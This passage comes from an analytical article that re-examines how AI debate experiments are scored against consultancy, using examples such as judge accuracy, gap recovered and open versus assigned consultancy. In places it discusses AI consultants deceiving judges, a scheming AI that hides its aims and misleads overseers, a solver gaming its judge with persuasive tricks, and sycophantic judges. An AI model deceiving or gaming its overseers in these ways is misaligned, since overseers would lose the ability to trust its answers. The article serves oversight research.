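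The number of answers matters because guessing is easier with two. If the readers who didn't know an answer guessed at random among the four, an accuracy of 89% would mean that they knew about 85% of the answers. With only two options, they would have scored about 93%. With 93% as the ceiling, the human gap recovered would be 86% (our arithmetic). However, the experimenters kept the most tempting wrong answer, so removing the other two may have helped less than this.

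The floor is uncertain because it comes from only 24 questions, but it matters less than the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, raising the floor from 55% to 65% lowers the gap recovered from 73% to 66%. With a ceiling of 89%, the same change lowers it from 97% to 96%, because accuracy with debate is so close to the ceiling that the floor hardly affects the result (our arithmetic).

AI judges can answer the same question repeatedly, so Khan and colleagues could test them on the 47 questions and also on a larger set of 400. They don't state which set gives their more precise figures of 75.6% for debate and 92.5% for the informed judge, but both figures fit the larger one. Each judge saw every question in both orders, so 605 and 740 correct verdicts out of 800 would produce these figures, while no whole number of correct verdicts out of 94 gives either. The 48% for the blind judge may come from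 the smaller set. Mixing the two sets would probably make little difference, because the researchers also calculated the gap recovered using only the larger set and got about 60% for debate.

When the same calculation was repeated with several AI judges, debate recovered more of the gap with stronger judges, while consultancy recovered less. Consultancy accuracy hardly changed from weaker to stronger judges, but stronger judges were more accurate when they could read the story, which raised the ceiling. If consultancy accuracy stays at 54% and the floor at 48%, raising the ceiling from 80% to 92.5% lowers the gap recovered from 19% to 13% (our arithmetic). The gap recovered can therefore fall without judges becoming less accurate.

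### When the floor is a rival method

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap in their 2026 training experiment. This may look like a worse result than Khan and colleagues' 60%, but the two figures measure different things. The 45% refers to the accuracy of the model that solves the problems, not the judge's. Its floor is the best accuracy the solver reached when trained without a critic, and its ceiling is the best accuracy it reached when trained on the answer key:

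(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 = 45%.

Debate therefore added about 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points. The floor already includes the gains from ordinary training with an AI judge, so it is much harder to beat than a blind judge. If the floor were instead the 66.70% that the judge model scored by solving the problems itself, debate would recover 76% of the gap and training without a critic would recover 56% (our arithmetic).

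Dividing by such a small gap also makes the result sensitive to chance. Kenton and colleagues give a lower confidence limit for each peak. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if the true peak with the answer key were at its limit of 75.85%, but only 23% if instead the true peak with debate were at its limit of 73.69% (our arithmetic).

A comparison later in training would show a larger benefit from debate, because accuracy had by then fallen in the runs without a critic.

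### The judge's own earlier answer

A blind test usually involves different people or different questions from the debates it is compared with. If each judge answers before and after the debate, the person and the question stay the same, and whatever that judge already knew or wrongly believed affects both answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used this design, as did Carro and colleagues in an October 2026 study.

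The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In the supersonic example, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that it funded exploratory research but concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants answered the specific question again after either reading three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning the model, which acted as a consultant.

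The specific statements followed from the general ones, so a judge with a false general belief would tend to choose the false specific statement too. Because about half of the judges started with the false general belief, the researchers could measure how often debate led judges to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct answer.

The study included 507 human judges across five experiments, but the main comparison involves only the 92 who read a debate alone and the 80 who questioned a consultant. We calculated the counts in the table from the published percentages.

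| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and the decline after consultancy was not. Accuracy was nearly the same before and after consultancy, even though consultants changed the answers of 34 out of 80 judges, compared with 23 out of 92 for debate. The changes after consultancy went in both directions about equally often. A separate blind group would have revealed only the net change.

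Judges' average confidence also rose under both protocols, from 58% to 68% after debate and from 57% to 73% after consultancy. The increase was larger after consultancy, even though consultancy didn't make judges more accurate.

### Final accuracy or change in accuracy

After the sessions, debate judges were 8.9 percentage points more accurate than consultancy judges. Debate raised accuracy by 16.3 points from where the judges started, while consultancy lowered it by 2.5, a difference of 18.8. This difference is about twice as large as the first because the debate judges started 9.95 points behind.

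Most of this head start for consultancy came from judges with false general beliefs. In the consultancy group, 37.5% of these judges chose the correct specific statement at the start, compared with 20.0% in the debate group. Among judges with true general beliefs, about 60% chose correctly at the start in both groups. The debate group also had a slightly larger share of judges with false general beliefs, but by our calculation that accounts for only about two of the ten points.

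Whether debate's advantage over consultancy is statistically significant depends on the comparison. We calculate a p-value of about 0.25 for the difference in final accuracy and about 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests, for the difference in how much accuracy changed.

#### Regression to the mean

The change in accuracy is the fairer comparison if the debate judges really knew less at the start. But many first answers were probably guesses, and a group that guesses unluckily will tend to do better the second time even if it learns nothing (regression to the mean). The difference in starting accuracy could be due to chance (p of about 0.19; our arithmetic).

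If the starting difference were pure luck and had no effect on later answers, debate's advantage would be the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy. If it reflected a stable difference in knowledge that would have persisted without the sessions, the advantage would be 18.8 points. An estimate between the two comes from comparing judges who gave the same kind of first answer:

- Of the judges who started out right, 34 of 38 (89%) were still right after debate and 23 of 41 (56%) after consultancy.
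- Of the judges who started out wrong, 19 of 54 (35%) were right after debate and 16 of 39 (41%) after consultancy.

If both groups had started with the same share of correct answers, these rates would give debate an advantage of about 12 points (p of about 0.08, by our calculation). Judges in debate corrected no larger a share of their initial wrong answers than judges in consultancy did. Debate's advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. People who question a consultant seem to follow whatever it argues, which corrects some mistakes and creates about as many new ones.

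Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain all of the improvement after debate. If judges had guessed again at random, accuracy would have risen towards 50%, but it reached 57.6%, and corrections outnumbered new mistakes by nearly five to one. None of the five experiments included a group that answered twice without reading anything in between, which would have shown how often people change their answers unprompted.

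In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other group of 105. The group with the lowest starting accuracy therefore improved most, as expected from regression to the mean, although people who start with more mistakes also have more to correct.

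Combining all three groups gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. By our arithmetic, debate then leads consultancy by 9.9 points in final accuracy and 12.7 points in change in accuracy, so the two comparisons give similar results. About 10 points is a better estimate of the improvement under debate in this study than the 16 points from the main comparison. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.1 on either comparison, because only 80 people took part in consultancy.

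In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the groups started less than two points apart in accuracy, so comparing final accuracy and comparing the change in accuracy also gave similar results. Debate was ahead by about 10 points in final accuracy and about 8 in change (our arithmetic).

#### Answering a different question afterwards

In another experiment, Carro and colleagues asked 89 judges about a different claim after the debate, to see whether what they had learned carried over to the wider topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the second. Because the questions were different, the researchers compared the second result with chance rather than with each judge's earlier answer. It was not significantly better than chance.

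Final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debates, which suggests that the benefit of debate carries over. This evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher.

### Earlier answers from AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, these models already answered most questions correctly, so they were closer to the unaided judges described above than to people who knew little about the topics.

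| AI judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate | p (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, became much less accurate. Final accuracy alone would be misleading here, because Claude Sonnet 4 was right 78.9% of the time after debate, far more often than the human judges, but had been right even more often before debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks, and these models had probably seen the relevant facts in training.

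To create judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered average starting accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the averages for the other three large models didn't change significantly.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. For Claude Sonnet 4, average accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8% after debate and from 51.5% to 48.0% after consultancy. The table separates the judges by the belief they were told to hold.

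| Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The true general belief | 91.4%, 93.4% | 92.0%, 75.0% |
| The false general belief | 13.1%, 8.1% | 11.0%, 21.0% |

Consultancy moved both groups towards 50%, as one would expect if the judge often deferred to a consultant that was wrong half the time. After debate, both groups moved slightly closer to the belief in their instructions, though neither change was significant.

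A person's first answer reflects what they believed before the debate, but these models' first answers mostly reflect an instruction. They were prompted to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict for a model, so a judge that keeps its wrong answer may be following its prompt rather than failing to see which debater was right.

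## How the choice of measure changes debate's reported gain over consultancy

Most of debate's reported gains are measured against consultancy with assigned sides, so they depend on how badly judges do when their only adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Defenders of this comparison call it a worst-case model of training on human approval. Critics reply that a judge who hears both sides will beat one who half the time hears only the wrong side, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether debate itself works.

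### The dispute over assigned consultancy

A model that learns from human ratings may come to tell raters what they want to hear, but experimenters can't count on this happening during a study. Michael and colleagues assigned wrong answers, which let them observe deception without waiting for a model to develop it.

The even split also makes the results easier to interpret, because a judge who always defers to the consultant scores only 50%, and anything above that must come from the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments gave this defense in a reply to Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024), adding that nobody intended to answer real questions with a consultant who is wrong half the time.

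Assigning sides also gives a more precise estimate of how often judges believe a consultant who defends a wrong answer. In 100 sessions with assigned sides, about 50 consultants defend a wrong answer, and if judges believe 40% of them, the standard error of that rate is about 7 percentage points. If the AI chose its own side and was right 90% of the time, only about 10 consultants would defend a wrong answer, and the standard error would be 15 points (our arithmetic).

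Roger argues that researchers should let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Developers would train it to pick an answer and justify it as convincingly as possible, using the judge's confidence as the reward. After training, they would take the consultant's choice as the final answer without asking the judge. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, even a scheming AI that hides its real aims would get the highest reward by defending the truth. Roger describes ordinary consultancy as roughly a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so he expects it to lose to debate almost every time.

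He also thinks open consultancy could beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose that arguments for the correct answer have an average convincingness of 0.6 and arguments for the wrong one 0.5, but the judge's reaction to each varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge who compares the two arguments will pick the correct answer only about 59% of the time (our arithmetic). A consultant who can't predict these reactions does best by defending the correct answer every time, so open consultancy always gives the correct answer. Open consultancy also lets the consultant work through a long calculation before committing to an answer. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do this, because the calculation may support its opponent.

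Khan, the lead author of the 2024 study on persuasive debaters, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A consultant could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either. In a debate, the judge can accept only one, and each debater can attack the other's proof. Khan therefore sees no reason to assume that truth is more convincing in consultancy. If it isn't, a scheming AI that can choose its side can mislead the judge on every question, whereas assigned consultancy forces it to defend the truth half of the time. Roger replies that people who know they can't tell good arguments from bad on some question should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI.

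The researcher who defended the even split objected separately that a model trained by debate would also learn to choose the answer it expects to win with, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted this and agreed that assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. He still thinks people who want answers from an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative available.

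Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on the hidden-story questions if developers trained the consultant by reinforcement learning. The closest test so far is Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment on mathematics, where the solver without a critic was in much the same position as an open consultant. The solver's accuracy eventually fell, so the truth seems to have been more convincing only until the solver found better tricks. This result supports Khan's doubt more than Roger's prediction.

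#### Whose answer counts

Roger also commented on the open consultancy results in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. He wasn't surprised that judges did badly when the consultant believed a wrong answer, because he sees open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, and it can't catch the model's mistakes. On this view, studies should report how often the consultant chooses correctly. Kenton and colleagues preferred to report the judge's verdict because they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would receive in training.

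The exchange also exposed a bug. Kenton and colleagues had accidentally used the weak judge's answers, instead of the stronger model's, to decide which side the consultant would choose. Fixing this raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy above their accuracy in open debate, to roughly what the strong model achieved by answering alone. A week after the first version, they posted a corrected one that added a comparison of open and assigned consultancy.

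The disagreement has continued in newer work. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy as their main baseline because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it doesn't believe can make the baseline artificially weak. The commenter who objected to their use of macro-F1 also objected to this choice, arguing that if debaters say what they believe, the experiment no longer tests whether a judge can withstand an adversary, and the critic becomes just another tool for grading answers.

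Both baselines are defensible, though they support different claims. A lead over assigned consultancy is evidence that debate protects judges from deliberate deception, but not that a user would get better answers from two debaters than from one ordinary model.

### A worked example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose that a judge sides with honest consultants 90% of the time and with dishonest ones 40% of the time (*h* = 0.9, *d* = 0.4). In debates on the same questions, the judge is right 84% of the time. With assigned sides, accuracy in consultancy is

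½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 75%,

so debate gains 9 percentage points. Now let the AI choose its answer, and suppose it chooses correctly 90% of the time. Accuracy in open consultancy is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87%,

and debate is 3 points behind, although nobody has changed how they argue or judge. If *q* is the share of questions on which the AI chooses correctly, the two protocols tie when 0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.84, which gives *q* = 80%.

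| AI chooses correctly | Consultancy accuracy | Debate accuracy | Debate's gain | Accuracy if the judge accepts every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 84% | +9 | 50% |
| 70% | 81% | 84% | +3 | 70% |
| 80% | 84% | 84% | 0 | 80% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% | −3 | 90% |

Youden's *J* is higher for debate in every row. For consultancy, it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the debate judge is equally accurate whether or not the AI's choice is correct, the judge accepts 84% of correct choices and 16% of wrong ones, and *J* is 0.68. In the last row, macro-F1 is nearly the same for both protocols, at 0.70 for consultancy and 0.71 for debate (our arithmetic).

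The measures disagree because the protocols produce different mixes of errors. Out of 100 questions in the last row, the consultancy judge rejects 9 correct answers and accepts 4 wrong ones, while the debate judge rejects about 14 correct answers and accepts fewer than 2 wrong ones. If the two errors are equally bad, accepting every answer is the best policy. Consultancy is best when accepting a wrong answer is between 1.5 and 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, and debate is best above 2.25 (our arithmetic). Someone about to run the AI's code on a hospital's servers would probably set the ratio far above 2.25.

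The ranking of debate and consultancy can also reverse in real data, and not always in the same direction. At the rates Michael and colleagues observed in 2023, consultancy with human advisers would overtake human debate if the advisers were right more than about 86% of the time. Consultancy with GPT-4 was slightly ahead of AI debate, but judges were better at catching GPT-4's wrong answers than at believing its right ones, so consultancy's lead would disappear if GPT-4 were right more than about two-thirds of the time (our arithmetic).

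#### When the rates don't stay fixed

These calculations assume that *h*, *d* and debate accuracy don't change when the AI's accuracy does, but judges who know that the AI is usually right have good reason to trust it more. In the last row of the table, an answer that the consultancy judge rejects is correct with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.06), or 60%. An answer that the debate judge rejects is correct 63% of the time. A judge who knew these figures and wanted only to be accurate would accept every answer under both protocols. Accuracy would then be 90% and *J* would be zero for both, so debate would have no advantage on either measure.

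The AI's own mistakes may also be harder to catch than the wrong answers an experimenter assigns, as Kenton and colleagues found in 2024. If the judge accepted 70% of the AI's mistaken choices instead of 40%, consultancy accuracy in the last row would fall from 87% to 84% and the protocols would tie (our arithmetic). Debate might have the same problem, because when both debaters are copies of a model that believes the wrong answer, the copy assigned to the correct answer must argue for something it thinks is false.

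### One experiment ranked by three measures

The 2023 experiment is one of the few in which readers can compare protocols on several measures. The table gives each protocol's rank in brackets. The log score includes the small penalty for longer sessions, and a lower calibration error is better.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Log score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% (1) | −0.89 (1) | 0.11 (1) |
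| AI consultancy | 80% (2) | −1.16 (2) | 0.17 (tied 3) |
| AI debate | 78% (3) | −1.20 (3) | 0.16 (2) |
| Human consultancy | 74% (4) | −1.24 (4) | 0.17 (tied 3) |

Human debate beats human consultancy on all three measures, so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of measure. With GPT-4, consultancy leads by two points on accuracy and 0.04 on the log score, while debate has a calibration error 0.01 lower. These GPT-4 differences are too small to show which protocol is better. If the protocols were equally good, an accuracy gap of two points or more would arise by chance about three times in four (our arithmetic).

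How much effort debate saves also depends on what one counts. Michael and colleagues report that human debates were 68% as long as human consultancies, which matches the ratio of average rounds (2.7 to 4.0). But debaters wrote more per round than consultants, about 1,319 characters compared with 1,004, so debates were roughly 89% as long in characters (our arithmetic). The saving in quoted evidence was larger, with judges seeing an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies.

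The same gain can look bigger on a different scale. The 2025 study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reports that debate led consultancy by about 10 percentage points in accuracy, and that judges' final verdicts correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. The doubled correlation is almost the same finding as the accuracy gain, because the correlation is close to 2 × accuracy − 1 when the judge does about equally well on true and false claims. That formula gives 0.40 for debate and 0.20 for consultancy (our arithmetic).

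Testing each protocol separately for significance can also mislead. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge without telling it what to believe, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = 0.041) and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate (p = 0.068). The two declines differ by only about 1.5 percentage points, and their direct comparisons of final accuracy found no significant difference between the protocols for this judge. The results therefore don't establish that consultancy harms this judge and debate doesn't, even though only the decline after consultancy is significant at the 5% level.

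### How an over-agreeing judge inflates the gain

Language models trained on human ratings often agree with whoever is talking to them. A judge with this tendency can't favor both sides of a debate, because it has to reject one. In consultancy, such a judge accepts both honest and dishonest consultants more often. Almost every honest consultant already succeeds, so most of the additional acceptances go to dishonest ones.

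The judge in the worked example shows how large this effect can be. We can model this judge as accepting any argument that seems stronger than some threshold, with perceived strength normally distributed for each kind of consultant. Acceptance rates of 90% and 40% then mean that the average honest argument seems about 1.5 standard deviations stronger than the average dishonest one. If the threshold drops until the judge agrees with 90% of all consultants, the judge accepts about 99% of honest consultants and 81% of dishonest ones. Accuracy in consultancy falls from 75% to 59%, and debate's gain rises from 9 points to 25, even though the judge is no worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones (our arithmetic).

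Switching to *J* doesn't solve the problem, because *J* falls from 0.50 to about 0.18. A measure based on ranking would be unaffected. It would measure how often the judge gives a higher probability to an honest argument than to a dishonest one, which in this model is 86% of the time at both thresholds (our arithmetic).

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge partly to reduce its tendency to agree with consultants. Debate led consultancy by 9 points in their study. In Khan and colleagues' study, where the judge nearly always agreed with the best consultants, debate's lead over those consultants was about 22 points. The two studies also used different debaters and question sets, so the judge's tendency to agree may explain only part of the difference.

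A judge can also be too suspicious. Elasky and colleagues' original prompt had this effect, which lowered consultancy scores and so widened debate's lead. For the larger Qwen models, they treat the 7.3-point gain with the simpler prompt as the more robust estimate.

### Double consultancy

If debate outperforms consultancy merely because the judge hears both sides, two consultants who never respond to each other should do nearly as well as debaters. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with two new baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the judge's probabilities. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees what the other has written.

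Averaging the judge's probabilities from two consultancies, one for each answer, can correct for a judge who agrees with every consultant. Suppose the judge assigns 95% probability to the correct answer when a consultant argues for it, and 85% to the wrong answer when a consultant argues for that. The judge accepts both consultants' answers, so single consultancy is right half of the time. The average probability for the correct answer is (95 + 15)/2 = 55%, so ensembled consultancy picks the correct answer.

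| Protocol | What the judge hears | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, without replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Double consultancy closed 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate. The remaining 2 points may not come from the debaters' replies to each other either. Arnesen and colleagues used the same models for all three forms of consultancy and had trained them to persuade a judge who heard only one side. The debaters had trained against an opponent, which seems to have taught them to quote more evidence. The researchers suggest that this may explain the remaining difference, at least for the fully trained models.

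Hearing both sides should help about as much as double consultancy did. In the threshold model, a judge who is right 68% of the time with single consultants, and has no bias towards accepting or rejecting them, would be right about 75% of the time by comparing two independent arguments and choosing the stronger (our arithmetic). Double consultancy achieved the same accuracy. For the human consultants of 2023, the calculation predicts 84%, equal to the accuracy of human debate. It is only a rough guide, however, because it predicts 89% for GPT-4, far above the 78% that judges reached in AI debate. The 2023 experiment did not include double consultancy, which might have shown whether debate was necessary for the much-cited 10-point lead.

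#### Results from 2026

Elasky and colleagues tried a second consultant on coding problems, partly to check that debate's gain didn't come just from using more computation. The second consultant raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen models (p = 0.24), compared with debate's 14-point gain, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller ones (p = 0.003).

The second consultant had a different job in each experiment, which would explain why this result seems to contradict Arnesen and colleagues. In the reading experiment, it defended the opposite answer, so the judge always heard a case for the truth. In the coding experiment, it wrote and defended its own solution, so the judge lacked the independent check on the first solution that it apparently needed.

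Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, report a result less favorable to debate. They asked pairs of strong models graduate-level and expert questions and kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right, so each model defended an answer it had chosen. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

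In the debates, each model had to keep its original answer for five turns. In double consultancy, each model wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's. Jiang and colleagues' own protocol instructs the models to identify the source of their disagreement and lets either change its answer. For each benchmark, the table shows our average over the four combinations of judge and model pair.

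| Benchmark | Unaided judge | Double consultancy | Debate | Collaborative protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% |
| All | 20% | 57% | 49% | 62% |

In the paper's headline result, the collaborative protocol beat debate by about 13 points. Double consultancy also beat debate, by about 8 points on average and in 8 of the 12 conditions. Jiang and colleagues write that interactive protocols generally outperform double consultancy. This is true of their collaborative protocol, which did so in 9 of the 12 conditions, but not of debate.

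Nearly three-quarters of debate's deficit comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Debate judges scored 38% there, while picking one of the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%. The judges must have chosen the wrong model's answer more often than the right one, or sometimes picked a third option. Jiang and colleagues suggest that small judges may struggle to follow a long exchange on difficult material. Their tests with a stronger judge support this, since debate then did slightly better than the collaborative protocol.

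The choice of baseline matters in this study too. Every protocol looks like a large improvement over the unaided judge, who scored only 20%, but a judge who always trusted the better model in each pair would have scored about 65%, more than any protocol's average. The collaborative protocol also assumes, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, that the models are sincerely looking for the truth. Their result therefore doesn't show how judges cope with an adviser who is trying to deceive them, which is what assigned consultancy was designed to test.

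### What a paper needs to report

Readers can convert between most of these measures if a paper reports a few counts. For consultancy, it should report how many consultants defended the correct answer, how many defended the wrong one, and how many of each the judge accepted. These four numbers give *h*, *d*, *J* and accuracy with assigned sides, and readers can use *qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) to estimate accuracy for an AI that is right more often. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because 75% could come from *h* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.4 or from *h* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the first judge would score 87% and the second 63% (our arithmetic).

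Readers also need to know which answer the AI would have chosen by itself on each question, in both debate and consultancy. They can then check whether the judge accepts the AI's own mistakes at a different rate from the wrong answers that the experimenter assigned. Papers should also split the debate verdicts by the AI's own choice, because *J* for debate depends on how often the judge rejects that choice when it is right and when it is wrong.

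Log loss, the Brier score, calibration and ranking measures require the judge's unclipped probability from every session and any probability stated before the session. If the judge is an AI, the paper should explain how the researchers obtained these probabilities and whether they swapped the order of the answers. Readers need these probabilities for both the true and the false answer to calculate the reward for honesty on each question.

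Each record should also identify the question, the judge and the debaters. Sessions that share a story or a judge are not independent, and a reader who can't tell which ones do will misjudge how certain the gain is. Carro and colleagues have published their data and code, and Michael and colleagues have released a dataset from their experiment. Session records are more useful than extra summary statistics because readers can calculate measures from them that the researchers didn't think of.

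Recalculating a study's results can't show how judges would have performed in a condition the study didn't test. Studies that report a lead for debate over consultancy would be much easier to interpret if they also tested the judge alone and with two independent advisers on the same questions, and reported how often the AI was right when it chose its own answer.
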